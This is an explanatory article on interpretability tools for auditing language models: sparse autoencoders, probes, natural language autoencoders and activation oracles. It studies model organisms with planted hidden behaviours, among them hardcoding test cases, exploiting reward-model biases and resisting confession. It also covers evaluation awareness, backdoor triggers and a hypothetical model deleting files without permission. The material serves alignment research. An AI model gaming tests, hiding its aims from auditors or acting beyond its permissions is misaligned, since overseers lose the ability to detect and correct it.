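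Three successes are encouraging but could be luck. If the SAE made no difference and exactly three of the 32 runs succeeded, all three would be SAE runs about 11% of the time. This target was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to choose the filter's threshold. The agent did much better on it with other tools, finding the fault in all 16 runs with scaffolded user sampling and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

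None of the white-box tools helped the agent audit the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The model is unlikely to represent its exception for Anthropic's staff when the prompts don't mention Anthropic. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the missing clue. The agent then found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and all 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with SFT.

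Named directions had mixed results. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because targets often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. The researchers computed the honesty direction from a single pair of conversations, so it may have included much besides honesty. A second direction, based on several pairs of answers that began with either a confession or an ordinary phrase, worked better. This second direction and the activation oracles were the strongest white-box tools, and each beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

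### Why good evidence didn't lead to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge model that already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

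Agents often used tools poorly. They typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use it often. With prefilling, they often began the target's answer with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding solves this problem by generating many inputs automatically. Poor tool use is unlikely to explain the SAE's poor result, because the SAE tool returns the same list however often the agent calls it.

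Tools could also distract the agent from a better approach. The default agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With access to the Petri transcripts, it did so in only 37, apparently because it relied on the transcripts and explored less on its own. A long list of features could have the same effect, since the agent has to work out which features matter without knowing what it is looking for.

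Recognising evidence for a known fault is much easier than guessing the fault from the evidence. One target hardcodes test cases, meaning it writes code that returns the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knows the fault can see the connection, but the agent didn't know it, so it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hardcoding.

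This last problem affects much of the evidence for features. Researchers who know the answer can look through a list of features and find one that fits. To show that the feature would have helped an auditor, they need to compare how often auditors who don't know the answer find it with and without the feature.

### Does AuditBench count against interpretability?

One commenter on the LessWrong post about *AuditBench* saw the results as a significant setback for using interpretability in audits. The researchers had trained the targets to resist questioning, not to hide anything from tools that read activations. Such tools should therefore have had an advantage, but they mostly failed to beat tools that use only the target's text. Another commenter agreed but thought the results counted mainly against current methods, since researchers have tried only a few of the many possible white-box methods.

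The second reading seems more accurate for SAEs. AuditBench tested one SAE at one layer on 50 general prompts, and a small model had to interpret the labels. The agent couldn't choose new prompts for the SAE, look up what activated a feature, or change a feature and watch the effect. Developers rely on these steps when they investigate their own models. A stronger agent that could take them might get much more out of an SAE, although a stronger agent would probably also get more out of chat.

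Still, those who want auditors to rely on features have to provide better evidence than this. Auditors have no reason to trust a tool just because it might work under other conditions. The standard for the SAE also wasn't especially high, since the default agent had only a chat window and a small budget.

The success rates are hard to apply to real audits. The auditor gets ten guesses, which makes success easier, and a hidden behaviour such as flattery appears in almost every conversation. In another reply to the *AuditBench* post, a reader who had talked to its authors gave both as reasons for the default agent's fairly high score, since training a model not to confess doesn't hide some behaviours. An auditor of a real model has no judge to confirm which of ten suspicions is right, and doesn't know in advance that there is a fault to find.

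The researchers also found a fault that they had not planted. While checking the audits, they saw that many KTO models continued their answers by inventing a reply from the user. An error in the training data had caused this, and the invented replies appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an agent that reported the invented replies would have found a real fault but received no credit, because the ground truth in a model organism covers only the faults that researchers meant to plant.

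Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a fault that develops throughout training could be more spread out. In that case, even AuditBench's modest results for white-box tools would overstate how well those tools find natural faults.

But natural faults could also be easier to find with features. A developer can train an SAE on the finished model, which makes the SAE less likely to miss what fine-tuning added. Most of the 14 planted behaviours are habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which a model can have without reasoning about them. A model pursuing a secret aim across many tasks would probably have to represent that aim while planning. The reader who saw AuditBench as a setback still thought it relatively likely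 that interpretability would help to detect such a model, but knew of no strong empirical evidence for this.

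## Do other ways of reading activations serve auditors better?

Other methods usually serve auditors who know what to look for better. Linear probes detect a known concept more reliably than SAE features, and a difference of means steers a model better than an SAE feature chosen by its label. The case for SAEs is stronger when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, can also be used then. NLAs describe an activation in sentences. An automated auditor using an NLA sometimes found a planted fault from the model alone, in a setting where SAE features did not reliably help. However, NLA descriptions also contain made-up details, and NLAs take far more compute to run.

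AuditBench compared whole audits, so a tool could fail there because the agent used it badly. Tests of a single step, such as detecting a concept or steering towards it, measure the tools more directly.

### Detecting a concept the auditor can name

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better detectors than raw activations. They collected 113 datasets of short texts, each dataset labeled for one yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token.

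Their SAE probe picks the features whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128, and fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to those features alone. The team hoped that using a small set of meaningful features would make the classifier less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. They compared the probe with five ordinary methods that used the raw activation, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5.

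Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result makes SAEs look better than they are, because some will do well by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who chooses a method using separate validation data before seeing the test. With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner who had SAE probes in addition to the five ordinary methods chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare, or when the researchers had flipped some of the labels. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

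SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An auditor who relied on such a feature to monitor a multilingual model would miss most cases outside English.

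*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a result more favourable to SAE features, which beat both word counts and a probe on the raw activation at tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic text. But the SAE classifier summed feature strengths over every token, while the probe used only the last token's activation.

That difference probably matters a lot. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token for both methods, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probe use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, it won on 19.6%. When they also let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to weigh most, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues' features still beat word counts, which cover the whole text, so the features clearly carry useful information. But their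 study doesn't show that an auditor needs an SAE to extract it.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to an auditor's work. They trained probes on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user wants something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request.

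The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The harder test had 3,850 examples from different collections, with jailbreaks and innocent rewrites that were not in the training data. A probe that had learned only to recognise the training jailbreaks or alarming words would do badly on it.

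Linear probes on the raw activation were nearly perfect, even on the harder test. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the harder test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on x̂, the SAE's approximation of each activation, rather than on the activation itself. This probe was significantly worse on the harder test too. At least some of the useful information was therefore in the reconstruction error, so no choice of SAE features could recover it.

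The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team used SAE features to notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then cleaned the data for every method. Without this cleaning, the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets.

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority, citing this result, similar failures elsewhere and known defects such as absorption. They kept SAEs as one tool among others and turned to model diffing, model organisms of deception, and models that reason in writing. By December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had "become a big convert to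 probes".

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the auditing game, objected to judging SAEs by how well their probes perform. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. Nanda replied that he could have accepted SAE probes doing slightly worse, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE hasn't found the right concepts.

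Marks is right that a sparse probe could fail even with a perfect dictionary, because "harmful intent", as a dataset defines it, may be a mixture of many things the model represents separately. But the worse result from x̂ doesn't depend on using only a few features, so it is evidence against the SAE. Auditors can choose a tool without settling this dispute. If a probe that takes little compute recognises harmful requests nearly perfectly, there is little reason to use SAE features for that job.

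### Steering towards a named concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering. The team took 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the labels of Google's public SAEs, so every concept had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. For the methods that need examples, a language model wrote 72 texts containing each concept, and the team paired them with 72 ordinary texts.

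To measure steering, the team had the model follow everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. An answer with any zero gets zero overall, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

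| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
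| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The labels seem to cause most of the SAE's errors in detection. When the team ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the SAE closed about 90% of its gap to the difference of means. Wu and colleagues partly blame automated labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

Word counts came close to the best methods, so the detection test was probably easy. A language model that has to write about a concept tends to use words typical of that concept. The detection scores therefore can't show how well any of these methods would recognise deception, which often has no typical vocabulary.

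Better detection also didn't lead to better steering. The SAE features chosen with examples steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered very badly. An auditor with a good detector can't assume that adding its direction will produce the behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They report that SAEs come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Even the parts of the procedure that consider only a feature's meaning picked features that were surprisingly good at causing what their labels describe. AxBench may therefore have underrated SAEs by using the wrong features. But a supervised procedure gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they don't need labelled examples.

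Prompting's high score matters less to auditors than to developers who want to control a model. An auditor usually steers to learn whether something inside the model drives its behaviour. Telling a model in the prompt that it isn't being tested shows how it reacts to that sentence, which it may not believe. Changing the model's internal representation of being tested is a more direct experiment. To do this, Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used a named direction built from two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested.

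### SAEs for faults nobody has named

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Discovery produces concepts that the researcher would have to supply for probing or steering. They suggest using SAEs to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs, concepts that predict health outcomes, and accidental patterns that existing predictive models rely on.

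The distinction fits much of the evidence. The DeepMind team used the SAE to find the brackets without having looked for them, and OpenAI hadn't chosen its toxic persona feature in advance either. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts that Kantamneni and colleagues studied, the feature that best separated the two fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

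In several of these cases, though, a simpler method could have led to the same discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the formatting problems without an SAE, given more time. In the auditing game, a semantic search of the training data matched one of the SAE's main successes.

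In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature fired on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled as correct. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from the labels in 25% of cases. Logistic regression also exposed suspicious labels, but the single SAE feature was much more accurate on the sentences that were mislabelled according to the vote. This makes sense because the regression was trained on the faulty labels, while the SAE was trained without labels.

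Over all the sentences, the feature and the regression were about equally accurate, so the feature, which did better where the labels were wrong, must have done worse where they were right. Still, an auditor who suspects that the available labels are wrong has a good reason to look at a method that wasn't trained on them.

Marks defends using SAEs for a case between known and unknown concepts, where an auditor can name the problem but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model may have learned to give the answer a human believes is correct instead of the one the model itself believes. If the two answers agree in every available example, labelled data can't distinguish the two habits. With an SAE, a person could inspect the features a classifier uses and remove the unwanted ones based on their meaning.

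Marks's team did this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied too much on gender. The team removed the gender features without any data that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which Marks takes as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. Another researcher doubted that the problem would arise often, since developers could work hard to create the missing examples. Marks's argument is plausible for something like sincerity, where no list of words could replace the features, but a success on that kind of task is needed to support it.

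The largest doubt about using SAEs for discovery is how much they miss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing more than 90% of the features that produced them.

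To discover something unexpected, an auditor needs only one useful lead, so an SAE can miss many features and still help. Published examples show that SAEs produce such leads, but not how often, because researchers seldom report searches that found nothing.

### Descriptions that have to survive a round trip

An NLA replaces the SAE's fixed list of features with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the model's layers up to the one under study, reads z and produces an activation of its own. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the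 two:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its reconstruction error, as an SAE does. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning instead, because gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of words. Its reward is higher when the reconstructor recovers h more accurately from its description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

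FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always answering with h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The team prevents this by first training both copies on summaries of the source text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a model would be thinking about at that point. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning starts. Paraphrasing the final descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor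 mostly relies on their meaning.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. One NLA described a couplet about a carrot as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the text. Another description was right that a passage concerned Korean historical records but named a source the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

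A false claim can raise FVE. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, but removing false claims on a related subject hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history. A high FVE therefore doesn't make an individual sentence trustworthy. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information.

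The method has produced leads that researchers could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left untranslated, and later found such examples. A probe for "the user is secretly Russian" could have shown the same thing, but researchers would probably have had no reason to build one.

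Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, and reports signs of it on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. The researchers read descriptions for 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any one of them suggested awareness. A false alarm on one token in a thousand would therefore flag about 5% of responses, if the errors were independent. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for comparisons, not as an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, as it should.

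### The hidden-aim audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits the supposed biases of reward models. Earlier auditors had relied on the training documents that describe those biases. This time, neither the SAE nor the NLA was trained on the documents, and some of the auditing agents couldn't search them. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded only if their reports showed that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Noticing the chocolate in the model's recipes wasn't enough.

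According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA and in less than 3% when they didn't, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the response, some of which described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

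When agents could search all the training data, they also did better with an NLA, while the SAE gave no reliable benefit. The NLA's advantage disappeared when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the incriminating documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with the full data did worse, apparently because they expected the fault to come from later stages of training and searched there.

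The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. This is a poor result for SAEs as discovery tools, because the auditor needed a concept that the SAE's training text had left out. The test is fair for an outside auditor who has only the model, but it may underestimate a developer's SAE, because developers can include the model's own training data in that text.

The NLA's success is harder to interpret because both of its halves started as copies of the flawed model, which had been trained on the documents. The verbalizer might have combined a hint in the activation with what it had learned in training. The description would still reveal the secret to an auditor, but it wouldn't prove that the activation itself contained it.

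The choice of layer also helped. The team trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connects them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use, and training an NLA for each of several layers would take several times as much compute.

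### Putting questions to an activation

Activation oracles, which were among the strongest white-box tools in AuditBench, answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train them on activations for which they already know the answer, often because the model had a hidden instruction about how to behave.

An auditor can ask an oracle a specific question, which makes it more convenient than an NLA, but the question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess "yes" from the question's wording, whereas an NLA receives no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle confidently explained an answer about electronic locks with an invented story about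 memorable brand names. The team used a single narrow training set, so better oracles may be more stable.

### What each tool offers an auditor

| Tool | What it can express | Cost | If the auditor repeats the reading | How to check a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or difference of means | One concept chosen in advance | Labelled examples, then almost nothing per token | The same examples give the same direction | Test it on new labelled texts |
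| SAE | A fixed list of features, with gaps | Expensive training unless a public SAE exists, then cheap | The same dictionary gives the same code, but a retrained one may differ | Read the texts that activate the feature, then remove it |
| NLA | Anything the model can put into words | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, then about 500 tokens per activation | The wording differs from sample to sample | Compare claims about the text with the text, and test claims about the model's thinking by other means |
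| Activation oracle | Any answer to the auditor's question | Fine-tuning one copy of the model, then one answer per question | The answer can change with the wording of the question | Ask about activations with known answers |

The computation an NLA requires limits where an auditor can use it. Reinforcement learning for one on the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, roughly the point at which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a full reading impractical. Developers who want to monitor every token of a training run therefore still need probes or SAEs.

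Auditors can also use the tools in sequence. If an NLA's descriptions of a few passages suggest that a model represents its user as a grader, the auditor can write matched prompts with and without a grader and build a direction from them. That direction can score every transcript with little compute, and a second auditor can test it on new examples. The auditors don't have to trust the NLA's descriptions, because they use them only to choose what to test.

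An NLA might never produce the sentence if the model can't put the relevant information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may not be able to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it in the activations. They don't know how common such cases are, and an auditor who replaced every SAE and probe with an NLA couldn't notice them.

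## Does changing a feature change the behaviour it is named for?

Changing a feature often has some effect related to its label, but seldom controls the whole behaviour. One team removed features that stand for single words, and the model's scores for those words fell at most of the layers tested. Another team changed features that predict wrong answers, which corrected 35 answers but made 36 correct ones wrong.

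A probe or an NLA can show that a model represents deception. To show that this representation caused the model to deceive somebody, an auditor has to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Three claims about a feature

Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission while a feature labelled "ignoring rules" is active. An auditor who connects the two could be making any of three claims:

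1. The feature is active when the model deletes files.
2. The model needs the feature, so removing it makes deletions rarer.
3. The feature is enough to cause deletions, so adding it makes them more common.

Each claim can be true without the others. A feature might be active during every deletion only because it responds to the words "permission denied". The model might need a feature for file paths, since it can't delete a file without naming it, but adding that feature wouldn't make the model break rules. A feature that is enough to cause deletions may be unnecessary if something else in the model can also cause them.

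Recordings of activations can support the first claim. Ablation tests the second. If the feature has strength zⱼ and a direction dⱼ of length one, ablation replaces the activation x with

x − zⱼdⱼ

Steering tests the third claim by replacing x with

x + αdⱼ

where the researcher chooses α. Developers use both operations in their pre-release audits.

Ablation removes a feature's current contribution, so it changes nothing when the feature is inactive, whereas steering with a negative α subtracts the same amount everywhere. If the feature has strength 2 and α is −5, steering leaves it at a strength of −3, which an SAE with a ReLU never produces. A third operation, clamping, holds the feature at a fixed strength c by adding (c − zⱼ)dⱼ.

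### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

One way to ablate a feature is to run the activation through the SAE, set zⱼ to zero, and pass the decoded result to the next layer. This also removes the reconstruction error, which can be large. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so as much as 35% of the variance could be lost.

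In an invented example, the model's score for deleting a file is 10. The suspicious feature contributes 1, the other features contribute 6, and the reconstruction error contributes 3. Subtracting only the feature lowers the score to 9. Replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without the feature, lowers the score to 6 because this also removes the reconstruction error. An auditor who attributed that whole drop to the feature would overstate its effect fourfold.

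In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) avoid this by subtracting zⱼdⱼ once from the original activation and changing nothing else. Another option is to compare two decoded results, one with the feature and one without. In the example these are 7 and 6, which gives the right difference. But both runs then lose part of the model's activations, so its later layers may react differently from how they would in the original model.

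The auditor also needs controls for general disruption. One is to change a random direction by the same amount, but this is fairly lenient because a random direction may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control is to remove other features that were about equally active on the same tokens. The auditor can also test the changed model on unrelated prompts. If the model stops deleting files because it can no longer write a working command, its responses to those prompts will probably get worse too.

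### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steering experiment reached a large public audience but had few of these controls. In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The demonstration lasted 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked it to name a pet pelican and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

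In the research behind the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. They had labelled the feature using only the texts and images that activate it. When they clamped it in conversations where it had been inactive, Claude talked about the bridge, as the label would suggest. This is good evidence that amplifying the feature's direction is enough to cause that behaviour.

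Turning Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature up to ten times its recorded maximum doesn't show that Claude needs the feature to talk about the bridge, because turning a feature up can't test that. Claude has other features for nearby places such as Alcatraz, and some of these might be enough to answer a question about San Francisco. The experiment also doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strengths, since the setting was far outside the range the researchers had recorded.

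A less famous experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. One feature was active on many kinds of programming errors, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have had without the bug. With an extra prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt. General disruption is unlikely to explain these effects, because they run in opposite directions. Both settings were extreme, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feature matters in normal use.

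### What a feature reads and what it writes

Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, but the effect of steering with it depends on how its direction affects later layers. Liu and Deng treat these as separate properties and read both from the weights, without running any text through the model.

The SAE's encoder has a vector for each feature that determines which activations switch the feature on. Comparing this vector with every token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, shows which input tokens the feature responds to. Comparing the feature's decoder direction with the model's output matrix shows which next tokens the feature makes more likely. For example, one feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B makes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" more likely.

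By Liu and Deng's thresholds, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models push the model's output towards a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none do in the first layers, but more than half do in the last. Many of Llama's early features activate on a coherent group of input tokens. A label based on the texts that activate such a feature could describe it well and still give an auditor no idea what removing the feature would do.

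To test the predictions, the researchers ablated 100 features at each of several layers, using the prompt that activated each feature most. They measured the change in the logit of the token the feature was supposed to promote. A logit is the raw score a model converts into a probability, and lowering it by 1 cuts the token's odds to about 37% of their previous value. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar-sized features with no coherent tokens.

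Other features mainly affect which earlier tokens the model attends to. The researchers used the weights to identify features that direct attention. Ablating these features changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating comparison features. The ratio was 9 to 37 for features identified as attracting attention. Part of this gap may come from testing the identified features on the prompts where they were strongest. Even so, such a feature can have a large effect without promoting any word that would make a good label.

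### Removing features for single words

Features that fire on one word and its variants are the simplest to test, because everyone can agree on what they stand for. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features among 3.9 million from six models. They ran each model on 4,096 passages, subtracted a feature wherever it was active, and measured the logit of its word. As a control, they removed random features of similar typical strength from the same SAE.

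Removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of a model and a set of SAEs. The weakest result was for Gemma 3 1B with Google's SAEs, where 9 of 26 layers showed a significant effect. With another group's SAEs on the same model, 18 of 25 layers did.

Some of this effect could have come from the researchers' choice of features whose directions were close to a word's embedding. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and for output scores, so subtracting a direction close to "dog" lowers the logit of "dog" almost automatically. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing the features with others just as close to an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. The test also measures only whether the model becomes less likely to write "dog" next, not whether it loses the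 information that the preceding text was about a dog.

The effects were larger in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B with Google's SAEs, the logit fell by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last, which reduces the word's odds by about 2% and 23% respectively. These averages cover every place where a feature was active, which may be one reason they are much smaller than Liu and Deng's figures for the strongest activations. An auditor who reports only the effect on a feature's best prompt could easily exaggerate the feature's importance.

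Removing features in early layers disrupted the layers after them 4 to 16 times more than removing features in late layers. Some of this difference is expected, because early layers have more layers after them to add to the total.

The effect also varied between sets of SAEs. Cho and colleagues removed a word's feature and measured how far the word fell in the ranking of likely tokens read from the same layer. With the LlamaScope SAEs, 96% to 98% of the words stayed within twice their original rank, compared with 62% to 71% with Google's SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. They attribute the difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained, but the LlamaScope SAEs were for different models, which may also explain part of it.

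In a comparison of two sets of SAEs for the same Gemma models, researchers matched 627 pairs of features for the same words. Features from one set had clearly larger effects on later layers. An auditor who switches to another SAE therefore has to repeat the ablation, even if the new SAE has a feature with the same label.

### When an ablation changes nothing

Removing a feature may have no effect even if the model uses the concept. One reason, shown by the LlamaScope result, is that several features in the same activation may carry overlapping information, so the others are enough when one is gone.

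Suppose a model lies whenever two signals add up to more than 1, and each signal has strength 1.5. Ablating either one leaves 1.5, so the model still lies, even though the two signals together fully determine whether it lies. The auditor would have to ablate both at once to discover this.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed feature. If an auditor removes it at one layer and one token, the rest of the conversation is unchanged, so a later layer can use attention to retrieve the same information from another token, or recompute it from what remains. Removing the feature at every token where it is active prevents some of this compensation, but not all of it.

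A simpler explanation is that the feature was never active, so ablating it subtracts zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies this in a toy model that stores 22 known features in eight dimensions. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the model, then found the closest SAE direction to each known feature. The standard test counts a known feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with that direction is at least 0.9.

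Some features that pass this test are causally inert, meaning that the matching SAE feature never fires when the known feature is present. When Bal repeated the audit with a more reproducible procedure, 18 matches in the poor SAE passed and 3 of them (17%) were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 (9%) were inert. Bal's abstract states that up to 77% of the features that pass are inert, but this is misleading. The figure refers to 17 of the 22 closest matches in the poor SAE from the first audit, and according to the paper only one of those 17 passed the test.

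These five inert matches arose because the toy model had stored some of its features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one direction for each pair. Since Bal's matching ignores the sign, this direction counted as a nearly perfect match for both members of the pair. But the SAE's encoder lets only positive values through, so the SAE feature fired for only one member. An auditor who checked the sign would have caught all five.

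Steering still worked on these features. Steering against one of the shared directions raised the unmonitored feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. So a direction that is useless for monitoring a concept can still be very effective for steering towards it.

Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, far too few to estimate a rate, and one of their matches was inert. Ablating these features affected words for their own concept a median of only 1.6 times as much as words for other concepts, compared with 134 times in the toy model's good SAE. In these runs, the rest of GPT-2 received the SAE's decoded output, so the results are for a somewhat altered model.

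### Predicting errors and correcting them

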